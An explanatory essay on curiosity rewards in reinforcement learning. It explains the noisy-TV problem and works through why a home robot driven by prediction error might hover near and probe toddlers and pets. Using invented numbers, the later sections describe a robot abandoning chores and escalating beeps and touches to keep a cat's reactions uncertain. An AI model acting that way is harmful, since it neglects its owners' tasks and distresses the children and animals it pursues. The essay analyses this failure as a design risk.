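# Why curious home robots are drawn to people, children and pets

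## How prediction-error curiosity works and why randomness defeats it

In robotics and machine learning, curiosity is a reward that a machine computes from its own predictions, without a person judging its actions. Designers add it to keep the machine exploring when useful feedback is scarce. The simplest version rewards the machine for being wrong about what happens next. Researchers have known since the early 1990s that such a machine tends to settle in front of anything that stays unpredictable, including things it can learn nothing from.

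A one-armed mobile robot left to learn by itself in a flat might encounter a chair, a washing machine, a television showing static, a toddler and a cat. The chair stays still until something pushes it, and the washing machine runs the same programme at every wash. The behaviour of the toddler and the cat is harder to summarise. Which of the five holds the robot's attention depends on how its designers wrote the reward, and much of that depends on a short calculation.

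### The curiosity loop

The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. One neural network, the policy, maps what the robot senses to what it does. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. A second network, the world model, learns to predict what the robot will sense next from what it senses now and what it does.

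In one turn of the loop, the camera shows a chair at arm's length and the policy selects a push. The world model predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. Early in training, it may well predict that the chair will not move. The chair slides ten centimetres and turns a little. The robot compares the prediction with what the camera now shows, and the size of the mismatch becomes the reward for that push. The world model then trains on the new example, so its next prediction about a pushed chair will be slightly better. The policy trains on the reward, so the robot becomes slightly more likely to push chairs.

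The method depends on these updates working against each other. The policy steers the robot towards large errors, while the world model shrinks the errors wherever the robot goes. After enough pushes, the chair yields almost no reward and the policy drifts towards something else. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described the controller at this point as "bored". Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, call the method adversarial curiosity, though prediction-error curiosity is a plainer name.

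In the form that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used for their experiments, the reward is a squared distance:

r_int = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is the observation at time t, a_t the action, f the world model, and φ an encoder that compresses the next camera image into a shorter list of numbers. The encoder matters a good deal. When Burda and colleagues left it out and measured the error pixel by pixel, their agents did badly in every environment where they compared the options, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. They got better results with two kinds of encoder. One was a network with random weights that they never trained. The other learned inverse dynamics features, which keep information that helps a network work out which action the agent has just taken.

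### Why designers add such a reward

A household robot also has jobs to do, and its total reward combines the two sources:

r = r_task + β·r_int

The first term is the task reward, which the robot gets for doing what people asked, such as one point when the laundry is in the drum. The second is the intrinsic reward, which the robot computes from its own learning or surprise and which is weighted by the number β. The training algorithm treats both the same way. Schmidhuber (2010) noted in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning also handles curiosity, so curiosity needs no separate system. But this also means that rewarding the robot for watching static reinforces that behavior, just as rewarding it for loading laundry does.

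Designers add the second term because task rewards are rare. An arm that moves at random will almost never load a washing machine, so r_task stays at zero and the algorithm can't learn which movements were better than others. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, compare this to the situation of a three-year-old in a playground, who easily keeps herself busy even though college and a good job are much too far off to guide what she does that afternoon.

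Burda and colleagues tested the argument in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and zero otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

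Curiosity alone did surprisingly well. The same group trained agents without any task reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, then checked their game scores, which the agents had never seen during training. The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse dynamics features and in 70% when they used random features. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent found 11 levels. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent learned to keep the ball in play because losing its lives returned it to a full wall that it could already predict.

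These successes are partly due to the design of the games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out their worlds so that novelty leads the player towards the goal. When a game offered other sources of novelty, the agents pursued them. In Pong, for example, they learned to prolong the rallies while their scores levelled off. Homes are not laid out so that novelty leads a robot to finish the chores.

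### What training removes from the error and what it leaves

To see what the robot will do in the long run, fix one situation and one action: it faces the television and waits. Let y be a single number that it will sense next, such as the brightness of one point on the screen. Write the outcome as

y = m + ε

where m is the true average of y in that situation, and ε is noise that averages zero, has variance σ², and bears no relation to anything the robot can sense beforehand. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, split an observation in the same way, into a deterministic part and an unlearnable noise term. The world model predicts the value f. Its expected squared error, which is also the robot's expected intrinsic reward, is then

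E[(y − f)²] = E[(m − f + ε)²]

= (m − f)² + 2(m − f)·E[ε] + E[ε²]

= (m − f)² + σ²

The middle term drops out because the noise averages zero and the model makes its prediction f before the noise arrives. Of the two remaining terms, the first, (m − f)², is the squared gap between the prediction and the true mean. More data and training close that gap, so this is the reducible error, or epistemic uncertainty. The second, σ², does not contain f, so improving the model cannot change it. This is the irreducible error, or aleatoric uncertainty. For a whole image, the same sum runs over every point, or over every number the encoder produces.

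Suppose the point on the screen is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, so that m is 0.5 and σ² is 0.25. An untrained model that predicts 0.9 has an expected error of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. The washing machine has a lamp that always lights up (1) when the door shuts. If the untrained model predicts 0.4 for the lamp, its error is 0.36, all of it reducible. At first, then, the lamp and the static are about equally rewarding. Once the model has learned both as well as it can, the lamp gives no reward, but the point on the screen still gives an average of 0.25 each time the robot looks at it. In this scheme, the robot gets bored with something as its prediction error falls towards zero. It doesn't get bored with the static because the error there stops falling at σ².

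Burda and colleagues state the result more generally. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened, then even with a perfect model the average reward equals the entropy of the outcome, a standard measure of its randomness. Squared error is a special case of this reward, for a model that assumes noise of fixed size. With either reward, the agent will favour the most random source, so it will choose a big screen of static over a flickering bulb.

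The problem also gets worse as the robot learns. At first, nearly everything in the flat is surprising, so the television is only one of many sources of reward. Once the world model can predict the chair, the lamp and the layout of the rooms, their rewards fall towards zero, and the remaining r_int comes mostly from things that cannot be learned. A better world model therefore strengthens the preference for static. Lowering β does not change this order, because it shrinks the rewards for static and for useful surprises by the same factor. As long as r_task is zero almost everywhere, even a small remaining curiosity reward can decide where the robot goes. A designer could gradually reduce β to zero, but this would remove the robot's curiosity along with its fixation.

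Prediction error can be irreducible even if the world isn't random in any deep sense, because what a robot can predict depends on its sensors. If someone chooses the wash programme with a dial that the camera cannot see, the drum's next movement is partly random to the robot, however deterministic the machine is. Burda and colleagues list a poor learning algorithm and too weak a model alongside such hidden information, and expect all three to cause the same problem. If the robot's network is too small for what it has to predict, (m − f)² stays well above zero and the reward continues, even though a larger network could close the gap.

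### From white noise to a television in a maze

Schmidhuber proposed in 1990 that a learning system should receive reinforcement whenever its world model's expectations did not match reality. In his implementation, an extra output unit learned to predict the size of the model's error, and the controller's goal was to find sequences of actions that would raise that unit's output. In his 1991 paper, he pointed out that in a partly random environment, the controller will concentrate on the parts that are "inherently unpredictable" and collect reinforcement there, even though the model can't be expected to improve. He proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead, an idea now known as learning progress.

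The screen example came later, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), which compares two unproductive agents. One always stays in the dark, where its sensory input never changes and is trivial to predict. The other sits in front of a screen of white noise, where nothing is predictable. There is nothing to discover in either place, but an agent rewarded only for prediction error would leave the dark and stay at the screen.

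Schmidhuber had broadened his diagnosis by 2010, when he reviewed two decades of this work. He wrote that the original scheme optimistically assumed that a predictor would improve if the controller took it to places with high error. Where the error comes from noise or from the predictor's computational limits, the reward may hold learning back. The review illustrates the problem with a world of red and blue boxes, in which each red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box holds a generator of white noise. An agent rewarded for learning keeps opening red boxes, but one rewarded for error comes to prefer blue boxes, because the pattern in a red box soon becomes predictable and the noise never does.

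Pathak and colleagues describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The breeze is hard to model, and the position of each leaf is even harder to predict. An agent rewarded for its errors in predicting pixels will therefore stay curious about the leaves forever, even though they don't affect anything it does.

Up to this point, most of the case rested on argument. Burda and colleagues had not seen the effect in any of their games, so they built a test where it should appear. They put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The rest of the task stayed the same, including the one-point reward for reaching the far room. They ran agents with random features and agents with inverse dynamics features, each with and without the television, in 32 parallel copies of the maze.

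They write that the television "drastically slows down learning", but they show this with learning curves and don't quantify the delay. They add that some agents eventually reached the goal consistently when run for long enough. Later papers usually cite this experiment for the noisy-TV problem, the common name for a curious agent's fixation on random, unlearnable observations. Kim and colleagues call it the white noise problem.

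The maze curves record the task reward, so they show that agents reached the goal later, but not where the agents were in the meantime or how often they pressed the button. Attraction to the screen is the obvious explanation for the delay, and it follows from the algebra. But the button also gave the agents one more useless action to try, and the paper describes no run in which the button was present but did nothing. The extra action may explain some of the delay, though probably not much of it.

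Better evidence about behaviour comes from mazes where nobody had added a television. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues as a baseline in randomly generated 3D mazes. The agent was supposed to find a goal, and its nine actions included firing a weapon. Firing didn't help with the task, but the agent learned to keep doing it, which produced interesting images, as a television would. Savinov and colleagues call this kind of thing "couch-potato" behaviour.

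Savinov and colleagues also offer a thought experiment in which an agent has a remote control that brings up random pictures, possibly from a fixed set. After a while the agent has seen every picture but still cannot tell which comes next, so it keeps earning a reward based on prediction error. Novelty reward, another common intrinsic reward, is given for reaching situations that the robot has rarely visited, whether or not it could have predicted them. In the usual neural version, random network distillation (RND), one network learns to reproduce the output of a second network whose random weights never change. The reward is the remaining mismatch, which is large for unfamiliar scenes and small for familiar ones. A fixed set of pictures should therefore lose its novelty in time, though static that never repeats may not. Pathak and colleagues warn that reward schemes based on counting visits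 can fall into the same trap as their leaf-watcher.

### A television already on and a television with a remote control

Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is already part of the surroundings, like the leaves or a television that is already on, from noise the agent sets off itself by pressing a button on the remote control. The difference matters for fixing the problem.

Pathak and colleagues use an encoder to address the problem of a television that is already on. They divide the sources of change in the agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it, and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as moving leaves. A good encoder should keep the first two and drop the third. To get one, they train a network on the side task of predicting which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. The flicker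 of a screen across the room does not help identify whether the robot turned left or right, so this training does not push the network to represent it. If the features leave out the flicker, the world model does not have to predict it, and the robot gets no reward for errors about it.

That defence fails when the robot holds the remote, because the encoder removes only noise that the robot doesn't cause. The picture now changes when the robot presses the button, and that change is the best clue that it pressed. A network that has to infer the action must therefore encode something of what the screen shows. The world model then has to predict the next picture, and the prediction error returns. The experiments fit this reasoning. In the maze of Burda and colleagues, the television also hampered agents with inverse dynamics features, and the agent that kept firing in the mazes of Savinov and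 colleagues used the same method.

All of these agents ran in simulators, mostly mazes and video games with a handful of possible actions, so we can only infer how strong the effect would be in a robot with a real camera and arm. The same algebra applies to the robot, but it doesn't tell us how large the terms would be, and a real camera adds some noise of its own. Hou and colleagues (2025) still call robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. They argue that most existing methods for telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data, and that noise dominates exploration until that data has been collected.

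The second of Pathak and colleagues' three classes covers things that the agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by another agent, and they want the encoder to keep these. In a home, this class includes a toddler or a cat that crosses the robot's path. If the cat bolts whenever the robot's arm moves, it also belongs partly in the first class, things the agent can control, along with a television that the robot can operate by remote.

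## What makes people, toddlers and animals hard to predict

A cat and a screen of static can both give a curious robot a large prediction error. Static is pure noise, so what a point on the screen shows now doesn't help predict what it will show next. The static also doesn't react to anyone watching, and the television stays in one place. A cat moves around the flat, has habits and may react to the robot. More training reduces some of the robot's error in predicting the cat, but not all of it. For this reason, Kim and colleagues place animate agents, which move by goals or in response to others, between things that are easy to learn and things that are impossible to learn.

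People, toddlers and animals are hard for a home robot to predict for five reasons. Some of their movement is random as far as the robot's sensors can tell, their goals and moods are hidden, they respond to the robot, they change over weeks, and some of their behaviour is too complicated for the robot's world model.

### Where the error comes from

A toddler's foot can land a few centimetres from where the last step suggested it would, and a cat's tail can flick for no visible reason. The cause may be a muscle twitch or an itch that no camera can detect. More data will not remove the robot's prediction error in these cases, just as it will not for static. The error is probably smaller than for static, though, because a body can only move so far between two camera frames.

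Goals and moods add error because the robot cannot see them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a toddler stands halfway between a ball on the left and a parent on the right and is equally likely to head for either. The next step will carry the child 30 centimetres towards the chosen target, with a wobble whose standard deviation is 5 centimetres. If h is the hidden goal and y is the child's position after the step, measured from the starting point, the variance of y splits in two:

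Var(y) = E[Var(y | h)] + Var(E[y | h])

= 25 + 900 = 925 cm²

The 25 comes from the wobble and the 900 from not knowing the goal. If nothing in the room indicates the goal beforehand, no amount of data about earlier walks will remove the 900. More data does help when there are cues to learn, such as a glance at the ball before the child sets off. The first step reveals the goal, and if the child keeps going, the variance of the next step falls to about 25. A world model that remembers the last few moments could therefore predict most of a walk but not its start. Kim and colleagues made one of their simulated agents behave this way, picking its next object at random and then moving towards it predictably for several time steps.

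Responses to the robot can be quite easy to learn. If a cat bolts every time the arm moves, the world model will come to predict this as well as it predicts the lamp on the washing machine. If the cat bolts only half the time and nothing visible separates the two cases, the model can learn only the rate, however much data it gets. In both cases, the robot has some control over how much error is left, because it can try a sound or gesture that is new to the cat, and each new action gives the model something else to learn. The robot can't do this with static, which looks the same whatever the robot does.

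Children and pets also change. A baby who crawled in March may be walking by May, and a dog may learn to ignore a robot it used to chase. In the earlier calculation, this means the true average m moves while the model's prediction f is still approaching it. New data reduces the error, but old data goes out of date, so the model never finishes learning.

Finally, the behaviour may be too complicated for the robot's world model, in which case more data helps little but a better model might help a lot. Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, put a simulated infant with two jointed arms in a room with two balls and a caregiver that followed a script. When prediction error was the reward, the infant agent often got the caregiver to roll it a ball and then spent most of its time hitting the ball back and forth between its arms.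 Its world model still predicted these episodes badly after training on them. Doyle and colleagues conclude that the agent had found situations that are hard for this class of model to represent, and a toddler is surely harder to model than a ball.

The robot cannot use the reward alone to tell these sources of error apart. Under prediction-error curiosity, the reward is a single number, and an error of 4 produces the same reward whether it comes from a twitch, a goal the robot can't see or a network that is too small.

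### What studies of toddlers have measured

In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) found that children aged 12 to 19 months took an average of 2,368 steps and fell 17 times an hour during free play, or about one fall every 139 steps. A world model that never predicted a fall would predict nearly every step correctly but make a large error about once every three and a half minutes.

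The averages also hide a lot of standing and sitting. *Variations in Infants' Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion* (Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues, 2024) cites the same research as finding that toddlers were in motion 32% of the time. A model that always predicted that the child would stay put would be right about two-thirds of the time.

When toddlers do walk, their paths curve, zigzag and double back, even across open floor, as *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) describes. According to the paper, a child's steps become more consistent with walking experience, but the paths stay varied. A robot that watched the same child for months would probably get better at predicting where the next foot lands, but not much better at predicting where the child is going.

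Toddlers may sometimes walk without a destination in mind. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors*, which followed infants from sitting to walking, discusses earlier research in which children mostly ended a bout of walking in the middle of the floor and often came across toys on the way. But the infants in the newer study directed more of their behaviour at targets as they developed. This might make an older toddler easier to predict from the objects in view, although the child also has more places to go.

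Other parts of toddlers' behaviour are regular enough to learn. Some children take dozens of steps an hour and others several thousand. But Hoch and colleagues report earlier work showing that how much a child moved at home was highly correlated from one hour to the next, and between visits a few days apart. A robot that had learned how active a child was on Monday would still have a useful estimate on Thursday.

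A child's visible surroundings also help predict how much the child will move. Hoch and colleagues watched 40 walking children aged 12 to 22 months in a laboratory playroom, for about eight minutes in each of four conditions. The children moved more with toys such as a stroller and a large ball than with toys such as a xylophone and a shape sorter. Playing with a caregiver further reduced movement with the second kind of toy, but not with the first. A robot's camera could pick up both the toys and the caregiver, so in principle a world model could learn these effects.

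There is also good evidence that toddlers' movement changes over weeks and months. According to *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, children take more steps, travel further and fall less as they gain walking experience. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* used videos of infants at home and also found that more experienced walkers fell less. They did not stop less often, at least when counting only pauses longer than four seconds. A robot's knowledge of how often a toddler falls would therefore go out of date faster than its knowledge of how often the toddler stops.

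These studies show how much a robot would have to predict, but none of them tested how accurately a model could forecast a child's next movement. They counted steps, falls and pauses, and Ossmy and colleagues collected children's paths to train simulated football robots. Varied movement isn't always unpredictable, since a zigzag may be easy to predict half a second ahead and nearly impossible ten seconds ahead. The studies also don't cover adults or pets. Adults probably keep steadier routines than toddlers, and a cat probably makes more sudden moves than either, but these are everyday impressions, and we can't work out a prediction error from them.

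### A sleeping adult, a fish tank, a curtain and a fixed routine

A curious robot's reward doesn't depend on whether something is alive, so some living things should earn it little. A sleeping adult breathes at a steady pace and otherwise hardly moves, so the prediction error should soon fall close to zero. If the robot makes a noise, though, the adult may wake, and the world model has little basis for predicting what happens then, so the error can be among the largest in the flat.

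A curtain in the wind isn't alive, but it may hold the robot's attention for a long time. The robot can learn that the curtain moves when the window is open and hangs still when it is shut. But it can't see the wind, so it will keep making errors when it predicts the folds. Pathak and colleagues describe the same problem with leaves. Kim and colleagues likewise treat motion driven by wind and water as noise in their simulated room, although real curtains swing with some regularity and are easier to predict than the simulated noise.

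A fish tank falls in between. The fish have goals that the robot cannot see, but they swim fairly smoothly, so a model can learn to predict the next moment quite well. Like a television, the tank stays in one place, and the fish may pay no attention to the robot. But if they have learned to gather at the glass when something approaches, the robot's movements affect what it sees.

How interesting a person is to the robot depends partly on how far ahead its world model has to predict. If someone makes coffee at seven every morning, a model with a clock and a long enough memory could learn when they enter the kitchen and where they go first. But the model in the curiosity loop has to predict the next observation, which may be only a fraction of a second away, and knowing the person's routine does little to help it predict which way a hand will move next. Toddlers' movement is similar, with steady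 totals from hour to hour but irregular paths from minute to minute.

### An invented household

The table uses invented numbers to show where these differences could lead. In this example, the error at each thing depends only on n, the number of times the robot has visited it, and the robot always goes to the thing with the largest current error.

| Thing | Error after n visits | Before the first visit | After 10 visits | Lowest possible |
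|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.5ⁿ | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Washing machine | 0.1 + 4·0.5ⁿ | 4.1 | 0.104 | 0.1 |
| Static | 9 + 0.5ⁿ | 10 | 9.001 | 9 |
| Toddler | 4 + 8·0.9ⁿ | 12 | 6.79 | 4 |

The toddler's error starts highest because the robot has so much to learn about the child. It also falls more slowly, losing a tenth of the learnable part at each visit while the other three lose half. The remaining 4 is the error that further visits cannot remove, including error from random movement, unseen goals and the limits of the model.

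With the television on, the robot first visits the toddler three times. Over the next five visits it alternates between the static and the toddler, starting with the static. By then its error in predicting the toddler has fallen to 8.72. Its error for the static can never fall below 9, so from the ninth visit onwards it stays at the television.

With the television off, the robot visits the toddler 42 times in a row, until the error for the toddler falls to 4.096, just below the washing machine's 4.1. One visit to the washing machine cuts the machine's error to 2.1, and the robot then returns to the toddler for good. It never visits the chair, although one visit would have halved the error there.

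The robot's error in predicting the toddler draws it back, but less and less of that error is learnable. The learnable share is two-thirds at first, less than half after seven visits, and only about 2% after 42. The robot would look just as interested on its fortieth visit as on its fourth, but by the fortieth it would be learning almost nothing.

These curves leave out the child's development. Suppose the toddler starts to run after the robot has settled in front of the static, and the robot's error in predicting the toddler goes back to 12. The robot would leave the television for five visits to the toddler before returning. A child who kept learning new skills would keep drawing the robot back, and the robot would have something to learn each time.

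The visit counts depend entirely on the invented numbers, but however fast the errors fall, a robot that follows this rule ends up with whatever has the highest minimum error, shown in the last column. In a flat without static, a flapping curtain or anything else very noisy, that could well be a person or a pet.

### Predicting only what reveals the robot's own action

Pathak and colleagues' encoder φ, trained on the side task of working out which action the agent took, should remove the static from this contest. A second network, g, guesses the action from the encoder's features of the observations before and after it, s_t and s_{t+1}:

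â_t = g(φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1}))

Training adjusts φ and g together to make the guess â_t match the true action a_t. In the maze experiments of Pathak and colleagues, the agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing, so the side task required the encoder to keep only what helps tell these four actions apart.

In a test of the method, white noise filled a fixed region covering 40% of the agent's view. The agent with the encoder still got a perfect score at finding the goal. A version that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had learned the same task without the noise.

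The result supports the method, but the test was easier than dealing with a television in a living room. A television is noisy in one place, which gives the robot a reason to stay there. In the test, the noise covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went, so it added about the same error everywhere and gave the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. The pixel-predicting agent probably struggled because the noise masked its useful errors.

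Still, the encoder should discard information about a television that is already on and much else in the flat. The curtain, fish that ignore the robot and a toddler absorbed in a shape sorter don't help it infer what the robot just did. This would protect people who take no notice of the robot from its curiosity.

It has a drawback, however. Pathak and colleagues want the encoder to keep whatever can affect the agent, but the side task only trains it to keep what helps reveal the agent's action. Burda and colleagues similarly warn that these features may omit important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect. For example, a toddler running towards the robot from across the room strongly affects what happens next, but may reveal nothing about the robot's last action. If the policy receives the full camera image, as it did in Pathak and colleagues' experiments, the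 robot can still see the child, but its world model may learn little about where the child is going.

### When the toddler reacts to the robot

However, toddlers and pets often react to the robot. If the robot beeps and a toddler turns round, the camera cannot show the beep, so the child's turn may be the best visible evidence that the robot made a sound. The encoder then has to keep some information about what changed, as with the television and its remote control. Any error in predicting how far the child turns, or whether the child turns at all, becomes reward.

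The objection is right about the beep but doesn't apply to everything the robot does. When the robot turns left, the whole image shifts to the right, which is enough to identify the action. The toddler may also look up, but encoding this adds little. The same is true when the robot moves an arm that is visible to its camera. Timing also matters, because g compares one observation with the next. If the child takes a second to react and the robot chooses several actions in that time, the reaction will be paired with the wrong action. So the encoder is most likely to retain information about a living being that reacts quickly and consistently to something the robot's own sensors barely register, such as a sound or a light.

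An experiment with simple objects supports the general idea that responsive things attract this kind of curiosity. In *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) placed a simulated agent in a square room ten units wide with one or two blue objects, such as cones and spheres. The agent could move around and could push or twist any object in view and within two units. Its world model had to infer a missing action from the images before and after it and the neighbouring actions. The agent favoured actions that it expected to make this task hard over the next 40 time steps.

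The agent first learned to recognise its own movements, which soon became easy, and then turned to the objects. In the experiment with one object, the agent had it in view and within reach 59% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. By the end, it could identify its forward movement about 94% of the time and its rotation about 98% of the time while near an object, but the pushes and twists only 44% of the time. With two objects in the room, it learned to bring them together and play with both.

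The reward here was the error in identifying the action, while Pathak and colleagues use the error in predicting features that help identify it. The methods are similar, but the result may not carry over. The objects were also inanimate and had no goals. Even so, the agent spent most of its time with the only object in the room that moved in response to its actions and whose movements were hard for it to interpret. A toddler who reacts to the robot also fits that description, and a toddler's movements are much harder to interpret than a cone's.

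In the invented household, the encoder would filter out the television's static, so the static would no longer attract the robot even with the television on. If the toddler reacted in a way that the encoder kept, and the robot's errors in predicting the child stayed as they are in the table, the robot would settle on the toddler, as it did with the television off.

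## From attention to hovering and probing

With the television off, the robot in the invented household kept going back to the toddler. Few people would mind if it only watched from the doorway, but the worry is that it would go on to hover or probe. Hovering means staying near or following a living being when no task requires it. Probing means acting on a living being to observe the response, whether by touching it, making a sound or blocking its way.

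A robot with prediction-error curiosity should end up doing both if five premises hold:

1. The robot is still exploring while it lives in the home.
2. Its curiosity reward is large enough to compete with its chores.
3. Living beings are the largest source of error within its reach.
4. Coming closer, or touching, produces more error than watching from afar.
5. Nothing in the reward or the controller makes closeness costly.

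If all five premises are true, training will strengthen whatever behavior brings the robot closer to the child, and then whatever behavior makes the child react. But some of the premises are much less certain than others, and the premise that robots explore in the home already looks false for the products whose makers describe their training.

### How current home robots learn

The American company 1X began taking pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, in October 2025. 1X's product page, *NEO*, says the robot works autonomously by default. If it doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. Humanoid Guide's *1X NEO* reports that the company trained the robot's control network on recordings of remote operation and autonomous runs. If the network simply learns to copy recorded actions (imitation learning), its training uses no reward to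 which a curiosity term could be added.

1X also advertises that NEO learns with continued use. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the robot, ties this learning to the remote sessions, each of which helps improve the underlying model, although the advertised claim sounds more like exploration. 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a social contract in which early buyers supply data from their homes, but the company promises that the robot also works without data sharing.

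NEO doesn't yet do much by itself. SMARTmania reports that in one of the first press trials, a person wearing a VR headset controlled every movement, and the robot still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge. Merritt (2025) also notes in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that it still needs help.

Figure, a Californian competitor, tested its humanoid in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. It tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* explains that Figure used a fixed version of its model for each task and did not adapt it from house to house. The robot was therefore not learning from the people it met. It completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a similar model that had not first trained on recordings of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures,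 and nobody has peer-reviewed them.

Researchers do build robots that explore, but the exploring can happen before the robot gets any household tasks. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, describe a system in which language models invent practice tasks for a robot, write code to carry them out and save the code that works. To choose among candidate tasks, the system multiplies a novelty score by

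F = 4r(1 − r)

where r is the robot's estimated success rate with the skills the task needs. F is 1 if the robot succeeds half the time but only 0.36 if it succeeds nine times in ten, so the system favours tasks of middling difficulty. Most of this play took place in simulators. When Zhang and colleagues then gave the robot tasks to do, they switched off both the invention of new tasks and the updating of its memory.

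Switching off exploration doesn't always remove its effects. If a designer trained a policy with a curiosity reward in simulated homes and then froze it, the robot would keep the habits the reward had strengthened, possibly including approaching anything that moves. It might still follow a toddler, though it would no longer adapt to that particular child. Zhang and colleagues' system is less prone to this problem because it stores code that completed a task, not a policy trained on the curiosity reward.

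Robots may well start to explore in homes later. A 56% success rate is too low for daily chores, and SMARTmania explains that recordings from real homes are valuable because every home has different things in different places. A robot that practised by itself between chores could collect such data without a paid operator. Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions* that people might find exploration more acceptable in a robot's downtime than during a task.

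### When curiosity outweighs a chore

Walker and colleagues used a small model to work out how the balance of rewards changes a robot's route. Their robot had to check one of eight boxes and report the contents to a person at a table. It received a reward, r_task, for delivering the report, another, r_int, for each box it checked for the first time, and a small penalty for each step. When r_task was clearly larger than r_int, the robot reported straight away. When the two were nearly equal, it also checked boxes that added little time. When r_int was larger, it checked all eight boxes before it reported.

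Each box gave a reward only once, so even the most curious robot ran out of boxes and finished its job. Prediction error about a toddler may never run out. Say that a chore takes T steps and earns a task reward R at the end, and that the average prediction error per step is e_c during the chore and e_h beside the toddler. Over the same T steps, the robot collects

chore: R + β·T·e_c

hovering: β·T·e_h

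and hovering brings more reward when

β > R / [T·(e_h − e_c)]

In the invented household, the error never fell below 4 for the toddler or 0.1 for the washing machine. If a chore earns 1 point and takes 20 minutes, with one decision per second, T is 1,200 and the threshold for β is about 0.0002. For a 30-second chore, the threshold is about 0.009, 40 times higher. So a robot that reliably finishes short jobs might still abandon a long one. Most reinforcement learning methods also discount later rewards, which further weakens the incentive to do the chore because its reward comes at the end.

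A designer can keep β below the threshold for every chore on the list, so this premise need not hold while the robot is working. The premise is much harder to avoid during the downtime that Walker and colleagues suggest for exploration, when no chore competes with curiosity.

### What else is within reach

Living beings also have to be the largest source of prediction error that the robot can reach. A television showing static or a flapping curtain can produce more, as happened in the invented household, unless an encoder filters it out.

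Some chores might also attract the robot's curiosity. A towel folds and slips in ways that are hard to predict, so e_c may be much higher for laundry than for pressing a button on the washing machine. If e_c is as high as e_h, the robot gains nothing by hovering. Its curiosity might then lead it to play needlessly with the towels, which is a nuisance but less worrying than playing with a child.

It also matters who is at home. 1X invites owners to schedule NEO's chores and come back to a cleaner house, which would often leave the robot alone with the cat. The cat could then be the only animate agent within reach, and no one would be there to notice what the robot was doing. Closed doors help, as do the no-go areas that SMARTmania says owners can mark for NEO, because they keep the robot from following a person or pet into those spaces.

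### Why the robot might come closer

Each time the robot halves its distance to a child, the child covers about four times as many pixels in the camera image. If the rest of the room is still and the world model already predicts it well, nearly all of the prediction error comes from those pixels. Moving from 4 metres away to 1 metre could therefore raise a reward based on pixel error about sixteenfold. The gain stops once the child fills the image, and the reward falls if the child slips out of view below the camera.

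This effect depends on what the world model predicts. If the model predicts the child's position on the floor in centimetres, its error doesn't grow just because the child looks larger in the image. Coming closer may even reduce the error, because the robot can better see what the child is about to do.

Take the toddler who stands halfway between a ball and a parent, and whose next position has a variance of 925 cm². A sideways step looks smaller from further away, so the squared error in the image is proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance in metres. If we count the error at 1 metre as 925, it is 925/16, or about 58, at 4 metres. Now let the camera make out, from 1 metre only, whether the child is glancing at the ball or the parent. If the glance indicates the right target with probability p, the expected error at 1 metre becomes

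25 + 3600·p(1 − p)

If p = 1, the only error left is the 25 from the child's wobble, and the robot gets more reward by staying back. But the error at 1 metre falls below 58 only if p is above about 0.99. Few toddlers are likely to be that predictable, so with these numbers a robot that predicts images would usually get more reward by approaching.

Image size can explain why the robot comes near, but not why it would do anything to the child or the cat. For that, we need to look at the responses it can provoke. If the robot beeps and the cat bolts with probability p, count bolting as 1 and staying as 0. A fully trained model predicts p, and its expected squared error is

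p(1 − p)

This is largest, at 0.25, when the cat bolts half the time, and zero when it always or never bolts.

So closer isn't always better for the robot. If the beep makes the cat bolt 10% of the time from 3 metres away, 50% from 1 metre and 95% from arm's length, the errors are 0.09, 0.25 and about 0.05. The robot would then do best to hover around a metre away, where it is least certain what the cat will do. That distance probably makes the cat uneasy.

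Probing could then escalate. If the cat gets used to the beep, p falls towards zero and so does the reward. A louder sound, a step forward or a touch might bring p back towards one half. The reward includes no penalty for upsetting the cat, and it favours a new prompt whenever the response to the old one becomes predictable.

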